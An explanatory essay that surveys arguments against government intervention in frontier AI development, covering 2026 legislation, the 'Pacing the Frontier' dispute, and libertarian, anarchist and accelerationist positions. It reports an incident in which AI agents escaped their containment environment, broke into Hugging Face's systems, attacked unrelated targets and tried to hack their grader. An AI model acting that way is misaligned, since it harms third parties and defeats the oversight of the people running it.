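# Arguments against government intervention in advanced AI development and their premises

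## What governments propose to do about frontier AI, and who opposes it

Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the companies that build it, which in 2026 were chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Government intervention in its development means any binding act by a state, from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to banning the training of new models. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws on frontier AI, bills were pending in the US Congress, and the heads of several frontier companies had spoken in favour of slowing down.

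Opponents of intervention agree on little besides their opposition. Anarchists hold that the state has no right to rule, over AI or anything else. Accelerationists want technological progress, including in AI, to go as fast as possible, and argue that delay would lead to deaths that faster progress would prevent. Capability sceptics think AI lacks the abilities that would make it dangerous, or will not gain them soon, which conflicts with the accelerationists' hopes for it. Other opponents grant that the danger may be real but expect governments to regulate badly, abuse the power to regulate, or hold back their own companies while rival countries continue developing AI.

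### The ladder of interventions

Proposals differ greatly in how tightly they would bind a developer. From the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

1. A transparency duty obliges a company to publish its safety procedures and the tests it runs. The company remains free to build and release what it likes.
2. An incident-reporting duty obliges it to tell a public authority, usually within a fixed time, when something has gone seriously wrong.
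3. Pre-release testing obliges it to examine a model for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders do so, before customers can use it.
4. Licensing forbids a company to train or release a model without a government's permission.
5. Pacing deliberately slows frontier development, by agreement or by law, without necessarily stopping it.
6. A ban forbids a class of AI system outright, or until certain conditions hold.

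Real proposals often fall between two levels of intervention. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, models his proposal on the US aviation regulator. He would require independent testing of every model above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. This goes further than testing alone but is less strict than a full licence, because the developer may go ahead unless the government objects.

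The best-known call for a ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. It wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 50,000 people had endorsed the call when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

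Rules also differ in whether they apply mainly to models, uses or companies. Amodei's testing requirement is a rule on models, because whether it applies depends on a model's computing power. A rule on uses covers what people do with AI, whichever model they choose. For example, the EU restricts AI in hiring, and many countries forbid sexual deepfakes. A rule on companies applies to the developer as an organisation, for example by requiring it to secure its premises or protect whistleblowers.

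The choice matters because each kind of rule leaves a gap. A rule on uses does little about a model that causes harm inside the laboratory, before anyone has put it to use, and a rule on companies no longer controls a model once its developer publishes it as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

So an argument can succeed against one rung and fail against another. Suppose each month of delay in AI progress leads to many deaths by slowing medical research. That would be a strong argument against pacing but a very weak one against a duty to publish a safety plan, which delays almost nothing. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that regulators rarely have the information to weigh complicated trade-offs well. This is an objection to licensing but a reason for transparency, which supplies the missing information. Amodei reasoned this way about 2023 and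 2024. He thought detailed rules written then would probably have created paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic backed disclosure laws instead. Anarchists object to binding people at all, so their objection applies on every rung, though less is at stake on the lower ones.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the binding law requires developers to disclose their safety plans or report incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, sets similar duties. Illinois lawmakers followed with SB 315 in 2026. None of the three requires developers to get permission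 before training a model.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

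The US federal government has no comparable statute. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation; Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step and asked for more. The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but it would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

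House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opposing an AI bill therefore doesn't always mean opposing intervention, since some of this bill's critics wanted more of it.

In July Obernolte put the oversight provisions from the larger draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that increase with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared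 Committee this Summer*). McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick route to a law.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and they take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

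### The case for intervention

Supporters of regulation start from what economists call an externality, harm that an activity does to people who did not agree to it. A company that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Competition discourages caution, because a company that stops to test loses ground to one that does not. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Supporters also point to an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei (2026), in *We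 Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over computers across the internet. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. Supporters therefore consider it reckless to wait for a disaster before regulating AI, and governments already regulate aircraft and medicines without waiting for one.

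### The pacing dispute of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most of the argument was about milder forms of intervention. In a June essay, Amodei proposed stronger measures, including mandatory tests and a government veto, but he did not ask anyone to slow down. In July, the companies' own staff raised the question of slowing development, but they asked only for the means to do so later if necessary.

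On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown now. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who signed the statement, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that someone should work out beforehand how to do it.

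Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but it is less clear how widely the people who build these systems support it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao. The fact that others didn't sign is weak evidence either way, since people decline to sign things for many reasons. Some critics thought the statement too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, said it was "softpedaling" the danger.

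The signatories gave competition as their reason for turning to government. Industry leaders increasingly believed that a slowdown might be needed and that no company could risk starting one alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework with one another that outsiders could verify, on the grounds that AI was expected to move faster than legislation. The letter did not treat the framework as a substitute for government action. A few days later Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported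 that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in mid-September. He said he had changed his mind about a pause because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents would do. He had thought a pause pointless in 2023, he explained, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that researchers could now use the extra time well, and that even a year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

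His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. "Pacing does not mean halting", he wrote, and training would continue throughout.

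According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Altman had spoken in July of a need to slow down. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* that he and Pachocki have also called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary. None of this commits either company to a particular speed. Karpf objects to the plan because he thinks that it suits Anthropic and that evaluators without legal protection will end up depending on the companies they watch. He still supports intervention and wants stronger government enforcement.

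The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. David Sacks, his AI adviser, treated the matter as settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Its text leaves room for later "laws or regulations".

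Trump also rejected the international part of the plan, which called for working with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House did, though, take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Public opinion leaned the other way. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. Such a poll measures worry, and is only weak evidence of which laws people would accept or what they would give up for them.

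In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He would let states go further than federal law in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with every rule. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the liability passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Yet Amodei, the most prominent advocate of pacing, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Opponents of pacing use the same argument against him.

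### Three sorts of premise

Disputes like this one are hard to follow because each side's conclusion rests on several claims of different kinds. Writing an argument out as numbered premises separates them. Here is a common argument against licensing:

1. A government should restrict an activity only if the restriction prevents more harm than it causes.
2. A licensing office would often misjudge which models are dangerous, and would delay many useful ones.
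3. Frontier models will not soon be able to cause harm that existing law cannot handle.
4. Therefore governments should not license frontier models now.

Premise 1 is a moral claim, so no measurement can settle it. People test it by asking whether they accept what it implies in other cases. Many libertarians would say it allows the state too much, and would replace it with the principle that nobody may coerce people who have wronged no one. With that principle, they would hardly need premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is about government, and the evidence for and against it is how often regulators have erred, how long they took and whom they served. Premise 3 is about AI, and it can be checked against capability tests, controlled experiments and records of real incidents.

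The capability progress of 2025 and 2026 has made premise 3 much harder to defend but has not affected premise 1. On premise 2, it hurts the case for intervention, because a regulator that was slow in 2023 is even slower relative to a technology that changes every few months. Progress can therefore make the danger more credible while making regulation a less credible remedy. Amodei concedes that government is slow when he compares Congress to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

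Refuting a premise doesn't show that the proposal is a good idea. If premise 3 is false, this argument fails, but licensing might still be a bad idea because premise 2 is true. If the proposal is instead a duty to publish safety plans, premise 2 no longer applies, since no office decides which models developers may release.

The White House and Amodei disagree mainly about whether companies will restrain themselves without a law and whether China would keep an agreement. These are questions about institutions, which better capability tests would not settle.

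| Position | Deciding premise | Sort of premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchist and libertarian | The state may not coerce developers who have wronged nobody, even to reduce a risk | Moral | Philosophical argument, especially about imposing risks on others |
| Accelerationist | Delay costs more than the safety it buys | Moral, and about AI | Estimates of AI's benefits and dangers, and of how fast the benefits arrive |
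| Capability scepticism | AI will not soon gain dangerous abilities | About AI | Capability tests, including the length of task that models can complete |
| AI as ordinary technology | AI spreads into use slowly enough for institutions to adapt | About AI | Data on adoption, work and productivity |
| Manageable risk | Ordinary safeguards can contain misuse and misbehaviour | About AI | Controlled experiments, safety tests and real incidents |
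| Unreliable forecasts | Predictions of catastrophe are too weak to justify costly rules | About AI, and moral | Forecasters' track records and surveys of experts |
| Regulatory failure | Rules on frontier AI would do more harm than good | About government | The record of past regulation |
| Danger of state power | A state that controls frontier AI is a greater threat than the companies | About government | The conduct of governments, including US export controls on models in 2026 |
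| Rival countries | Other countries would not stop, so restraint only gives away the lead | About government | China's capabilities, its policy, and the means of verifying an agreement |

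## Anarchist and libertarian arguments from the wrongness of state coercion

Someone can believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still oppose every law that would restrain it. Philosophical anarchists believe the state has no right to rule, so they don't think a good purpose makes a law legitimate. Many libertarians share this view, though most would keep a small state for police and courts. Other anarchists oppose capitalism as well as the state, and they distrust AI laws for reasons that a libertarian would reject.

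### The argument from authority

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends the libertarian version in *The Problem of Political Authority*, a well-known recent book that he summarised in an essay for Cato Unbound (2013). He imagines a man, Sam, who raises money for a charity that helps his poor nephews and nieces. Sam demands contributions from his neighbours and cages anyone who refuses. Almost everybody would condemn Sam, including people who think the rich owe money to the poor. Yet most of them accept a government that taxes people for the same purpose and imprisons those who won't pay, and Huemer asks what entitles the government to do this.

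Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody may take people's property, harm them or threaten to do so, except in special circumstances such as self-defence, the defence of others, or consent.
2. Governments enforce AI laws with threats of this kind. A company that ignores the law faces fines, and people who resist face prison.
3. The moral standards that apply to private persons apply equally to governments.
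4. Training an AI model neither harms nor threatens anyone, so it creates no special circumstance.
5. Therefore a government may not forbid a company to train a model, or make it ask permission.

The first three premises come from Huemer's *An introduction to the problem of authority*. The fourth does not, but the argument wouldn't apply to AI without it.

Huemer mostly defends premise 3, that governments have no special exemption. He points out that nobody signed a social contract. He rejects the usual reply, that people consent by staying in the country, because it assumes that the state owns the country, which its defenders have yet to show. A majority vote doesn't create an exemption either, just as robbing you would still be wrong if five of your friends wanted to do it and three didn't.

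The remaining justification is necessity, since society might collapse into violence without a state. Huemer compares this to a lifeboat that will sink unless the passengers bail out the water, which too few are willing to do. Someone with a gun may then force them to bail, but he may not go on to take their money or tell them what to eat. He also has no special status, since any other passenger could have done the same.

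For AI, the lifeboat example is the most important part of the argument because it permits some coercion. If a training run carries a serious chance of killing everyone, then anyone, including a government, may use the least force that would prevent it. So a ban on such training can be justified even if premise 3 is true. Huemer's view rules out only a general power to regulate AI as officials see fit.

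Under the least-force condition, a ban can be justified when a duty to publish safety plans is not, even though one would expect an anarchist to object much more to the ban. The man with the gun may only force people to do what keeps the boat afloat. Likewise, if a ban would prevent a catastrophe and published plans would not, Huemer's principle allows only the ban. Defenders of the publishing duty would have to show that it prevents some harm itself, for example by warning people who could then protect themselves.

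Critics think Huemer has either conceded too much or proved too much. A reader commenting on *An introduction to the problem of authority* objected that the lifeboat example leaves libertarians no way to limit which coercion is justified. The reader asked why, if one may force passengers to bail water, a patient may not force a doctor to perform an operation the patient can't afford.

A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* argues that Huemer's reasoning would also undermine private property. Owners claim that strangers have a duty to respect their property and that owners may use force against those who don't, although the strangers never agreed to either claim. A laboratory that appeals to its ownership of its chips and models therefore relies on the kind of authority that Huemer denies to the state. Leaving developers alone is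 thus not a neutral starting point free of coercion, although this doesn't justify any particular AI law.

### Acts that only risk harm

Premise 4, that training harms and threatens nobody, is true of most training runs in themselves, since computers are only multiplying numbers in a building that the company owns or rents. But harm may follow from a run. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked when people may forbid an act that might harm others but might well not. He also argued, against anarchists, that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard attacked that argument in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, published in Mises Daily.

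Nozick pictures a boundary around each person, marking what others may not do to them without consent. He asks why anyone should forbid crossing it if the crosser pays compensation. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

Compensation may not be enough, partly because of fear. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month on edge, and a rule that compensates only the injured gives nothing to people who were frightened but unhurt. Another reason is that someone who infringes a person's rights first and pays afterwards keeps the whole gain from the deal, whereas the victim could have bargained for a share if asked beforehand. And some injuries, such as death, may be beyond compensation.

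Yet a rule against every crossing without consent would be far too strict, since nearly everything people do puts somebody at slight risk. So how likely must a harm be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights? One answer that Nozick considers sets a limit on expected harm. An act violates a person's rights if

p × H ≥ T

where p is the probability of harm, H is its size and T is a fixed threshold. He could find no principled way to choose T. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it has no minimum harm from which to derive a threshold.

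Pollution raises the same problem, as Zwolinski shows in *Libertarianism and Pollution*. Rothbard held that smoke entering other people's lungs is aggression, however useful the factory. The economist David Friedman pointed out that an absolute rule would also forbid shining a torch onto a neighbour's land. Such a rule would end driving, wood fires and most industry, and Zwolinski concludes that libertarians should give up the absolute version. Giving it up removes the easiest defence of premise 4. Once a libertarian accepts that people may impose small risks but not large ones, whether a company may train a model depends on how large the risk is.

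One of Nozick's examples resembles the case of a frontier AI developer. A manufacturer wants to use an efficient but very risky process that does no harm if all goes well. Nozick thinks the neighbours may stop him without compensating him for the lost profit. But he thinks people who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive must compensate that person, because almost everyone drives and being unable to is a serious disadvantage. A company that could sell safer kinds of software looks more like the manufacturer.

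Nozick's argument gives less support to regulation when several companies each add a small risk. These risks may exceed the threshold only when combined, and then somebody must decide which companies may continue. Nozick finds that nobody in a stateless society has the right to decide this, not even the strongest private protection agency. Any scheme for pacing all frontier AI development would meet this problem, since it has to divide a limited amount of progress among competitors.

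A libertarian can still reply that force is justified only against an open and imminent threat, and that a training run poses no such threat. This is a good reply if people could correct a developer's mistakes afterwards. It is much weaker if the first open sign of danger might come too late for anyone to stop the system, because the right of self-defence would then begin only once it was useless.

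Huemer has come to see the danger of extinction as a hard problem for libertarianism, his own view. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) wrote that until recently he had thought there were no very strong arguments against it. He argues that technology lets people produce ever larger effects at ever lower cost, and that whatever can do great good can usually do great harm. If this trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity, and among 8 billion people somebody will want to.

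Even a small chance of extinction matters because so many lives are at stake. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at about its present size, some 100 trillion people would still be born, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Huemer doubted that governments could identify every dangerous technology in advance. The only other solution he could think of was to watch everyone all the time, including officials, and he asked his readers for a better one. He worried about individuals misusing technology, so his argument supports keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands more directly than it supports limits on training.

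### Anarchists against capitalism

The anarchist writer William Gillis does not defend companies' property at all. In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Gillis takes the danger seriously but thinks it a mistake to treat it as a problem of control. The argument can be put as premises:

1. Methods for controlling a mind cleverer than its keepers also work on people, and whoever has them will be tempted to use them on people.
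2. A world government strong enough to stop dangerous research everywhere would be too strong for anyone to check.
3. A free society with many capable members could notice an AI that was gathering power, and could make a fight too costly for it.
4. Therefore people should spread the means of resistance instead of building central control.

Gillis compares AI to a gifted child whose parents want to break its will before it outgrows them. Gillis also rejects Bostrom's view that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. A mind able to keep revising its picture of the world, Gillis argues, must also keep revising its values, so very capable minds may come to want similar things. The argument is easier to defend without this claim, which is a hope about minds nobody has yet observed.

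The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that free people could resist. Gillis argues that the limits of computation would prevent any machine from predicting billions of complicated people exactly. Gillis also argues that hacking often takes social insight, and that an alien mind's social insight would be only approximate. This second point has become less plausible. By April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). The first point still holds, but an AI may not need exact predictions to win. Gillis's plan for deterrence also has a gap. Gillis expects the world to respond with nuclear weapons if it catches an AI trying to seize power, but only states have nuclear weapons.

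Dan McQuillan, of Goldsmiths, University of London, objects to AI itself. *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* calls it an anti-worker and anti-community technology. He blames it for insecure jobs, welfare systems that treat claimants as cheats, and huge energy and water use. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022) argues that AI appeals to governments because bureaucracy also works by abstraction and acts at scale. McQuillan has told Computer Weekly that governments are becoming more fascistic and so are unlikely to rein in the worst abuses.

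McQuillan's alternative is a network of workers' and people's councils that would question AI and, where necessary, refuse it. A review of his book *Resisting AI* describes these councils as a start towards direct democracy outside both corporate and state power. One of his precedents is the plan that workers at Lucas Aerospace drew up in the 1970s to move from arms to kidney machines and wind turbines. A more recent one is the GKN axle factory in Florence, which workers occupied when a hedge fund wanted to close it. They raised money to make cargo bikes and solar panels there instead.

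Both cases suggest that workers can find better uses for their own plant, but neither involved stopping a technology that people elsewhere were determined to build. A council might keep AI out of a hospital, but it has no control over a data centre in another country. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) also found, in their review *Resisting AI*, that the book lacked the detailed technical analysis to support its claims about AI's effects on society. McQuillan describes AI as statistical pattern finding without common sense. If he is wrong and AI is more capable than that, his worry about jobs becomes stronger, because a more capable AI could replace more workers.

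The Florence occupation shows where the two kinds of anarchist disagree. Huemer's first premise implies that the workers took property that wasn't theirs, while McQuillan presents them as an example to follow. In his Cato Unbound essay, Huemer answers distrust of corporations with another comparison. He describes a corporation far larger than any other, with a monopoly, trillions in revenue and armed men who force customers to buy, and asks whether we would trust it because every adult held one voting share. He thinks this describes a democratic state, and that anyone who fears companies should fear governments more.

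McQuillan sees governments and companies as promoting AI together. A follower of McQuillan would therefore oppose licensing for leaving the developer in charge with official approval, while a follower of Huemer would oppose it for interfering with the developer. Gillis wants severe penalties for secretly building up power, which could mean forcing companies to reveal what a market libertarian considers their private property.

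Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist who signed the July pacing statement, holds a more moderate view. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* quotes him calling the state "a kind of tragic necessity." He thinks AI might one day carry out enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of society possible, though an anti-capitalist would ask who owned the AI.

### Liability, insurance and private certification

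Market anarchists have to explain what would restrain a reckless developer if no regulator did. In Huemer's stateless society, people would hire competing protection agencies in place of the police, and private arbitrators would settle disputes. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*, a libertarian blog post, applies similar ideas to AI. It criticizes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to halt dangerous AI by tracking chips and building kill-switches into hardware. It proposes relying instead on competing certifiers, liability insurance, prediction markets and personal "guardian" AIs that protect their users. It concedes that central control works faster in a sudden crisis.

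Under liability, the simplest of these remedies, a company pays for the damage it does. This works well when the harm is limited and the victim knows who caused it, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Nobody needs to predict how an accident will happen. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so any damage beyond that costs it nothing extra.

Insurance can cover some of the gap. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their assets. On average one of them will have an accident, and the group can cover the damage if each company pays in a tenth of its assets. This works only if the other 99 companies are still able to pay.

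With human extinction, nobody would be. Nate Soares, of MIRI, notes that an insurer would happily sell cheap cover against the end of the world, since no one would be left to make a claim. He therefore proposed "apocalypse insurance", which developers would pay out in advance to everyone they endanger, as the price of being allowed to take the risk. Suppose a developer's next model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, and value each life at $1 million. The fair premium is then

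1/1,000 × 8.2 billion × $1 million = $8.2 trillion

or $1,000 for each person. Nvidia, then the world's most valuable company, was worth about $4.5 trillion in April 2026, as *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* notes, so the premium alone is nearly twice the value of the largest company on Earth.

The claim itself would be $8.2 quadrillion, about 1,800 times Nvidia's value. No developer or insurer could hold that much in reserve. Insurers also could not spread the risk among themselves, as they do with earthquakes, because the same event would destroy all of them, along with the courts and the claimants.

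These numbers only illustrate the method, and the result depends heavily on the probability. At one in a million, the premium falls to $8.2 billion, about a dollar each, which a large developer might be able to afford. At one in ten, it is $820 trillion. People cannot use the scheme to reach a verdict until they agree on an estimate of the probability, and a developer and its critics could easily differ by a factor of thousands. Nozick's point about bargaining also applies. If the developer asked people beforehand, they could demand more than their expected loss, and some would refuse at any price.

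Soares uses the idea to argue against premise 4 from libertarian principles. He argues that taking huge risks with other people's lives while keeping the profits is a form of theft, so a consistent libertarian can tell developers to pay or stop. Ideally, people would enforce this by refusing to trade with any developer who hadn't paid, but he doesn't think the world could organise such a boycott, and each trader would profit by breaking it. He therefore supports a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, as a last resort.

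Private certification has a similar weakness. People pay extra for a certified electrical appliance because they themselves might get a shock. Someone who buys access to a frontier model gets the full benefit of using it but bears only a tiny share of the risk to humanity, so a safety certificate is worth little to them. A certifier that depends on developers' fees also has a reason to be lenient.

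Decentralised defence has the advantage of not needing developers' cooperation. Huemer doubts it would be enough, because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He cites the Cold War, when the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that America would answer missile defences by building more missiles, which cost less. This one example doesn't show that the same holds for software or disease, where the balance depends on what attackers and defenders can do in practice.

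### Lawful force without a state

Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who has warned about superintelligence for many years, grew up reading libertarian science fiction and accepts that every law rests on a threat of violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written in April 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, he argues that violence by a well-run state differs from banditry because people can learn the rules and avoid it. He wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, the parties would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

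He argues that only universal law would work, because a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet from whoever built it. If one company were closed, its rivals would buy the chips, and researchers who resigned could be replaced. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay the disaster but wouldn't save 5% of the people. The same reasoning counts against private violence and local bans. It also counts against the market anarchists' boycotts and voluntary standards, since one well-funded developer outside the agreement could be enough to cause the disaster.

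The strongest anarchist reply appears in the first comment beneath the essay. The commenter agrees that predictable punishment under known rules is better than vigilante attacks, but denies that only a state can provide it. The commenter argues that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because it upheld norms that the king was breaking, not because of Parliament's official standing. States can also be capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

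Yudkowsky's own proposal gives this reply some support. No world government has authority over the countries that would sign his treaty, so they would enforce rules on one another, much as Huemer's protection agencies would. The reply is therefore right in principle that lawful force doesn't require a single ruler.

In practice it is much less convincing. The treaty's members would be states, with armies and the power to inspect factories, and the commenter names no other body that could do the job. Parliament also had to raise taxes and an army to win its war. An association strong enough to control the world's AI chips and forbid everyone else from making them would resemble a state in most of the ways that anarchists object to. Yudkowsky answers the fear of world tyranny by pointing out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating one. That shows such control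 is sometimes possible, though chips have many more civilian buyers than bomb material does.

### What more capable AI can change

Capability tests have no bearing on premise 3, that governments must meet the same moral standards as everyone else. Evidence that AI agents had escaped from a laboratory also need not change the mind of a libertarian who thinks that only open aggression justifies force, unless someone had released them on purpose. But such evidence matters to anyone who accepts Huemer's lifeboat example, because it helps determine whether there is an emergency that could justify coercion.

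Several libertarians now argue mainly on those grounds. In the *Reason* article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) calls Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction an extraordinary claim and complains that they support it with thought experiments. Huemer has argued that AI is over-hyped, according to an admirer's rebuttal, *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype*. If the sceptics are wrong about the danger, their own principles may permit the coercion they oppose. Greater capability alone wouldn't prove them wrong, though, since a very capable model might still be easy to control.

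Decentralised defence depends as much on who has the capability as on how much of it there is. Gillis's plan assumes that many people will have tools good enough to resist a hostile AI. A large lead for a few companies would undermine the plan. Strong open-weight models would help to arm the defenders, but also anyone who wanted to attack them.

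## Accelerationist arguments from the cost of delay

Accelerationists mostly argue from consequences, whereas anarchists object to coercion even when it would do good. Accelerationists expect AI to bring such large benefits that slowing it down would do more harm than good. They can therefore accept that governments have the right to regulate AI and still think regulation would be a terrible mistake.

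People often conflate four separate arguments for this view. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, appeals to thermodynamics. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that delay costs lives. The founders of the company Mechanize argue that nobody can prevent full automation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated how long mortal people should be willing to wait for superintelligence.

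### The argument from physics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the movement's basic ideas. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic, according to the podcast Bankless. Their argument against regulation can be put like this:

1. Physics makes futures more probable when matter in them captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, which is roughly energy too spread out to do any work.
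2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing this.
3. People should help to bring about what physics favours.
4. Control from above suppresses variety and competition, which holds the process back.
5. Therefore governments should not slow AI.

Premise 1 comes from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself into forms that absorb that energy well. England proposed this for particular kinds of system, but Verdon and bayeslord treat it as a law about the whole universe.

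Even if the stretched version were true, premise 3 wouldn't follow. The philosopher David Hume observed that facts can't show what ought to be the case without a moral premise. The "will of the universe" that Verdon and bayeslord write of following is a physical tendency, not a will, and people resist such tendencies whenever they repair a roof. One reader replied to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the chemistry, that doesn't give the woman a reason to die.

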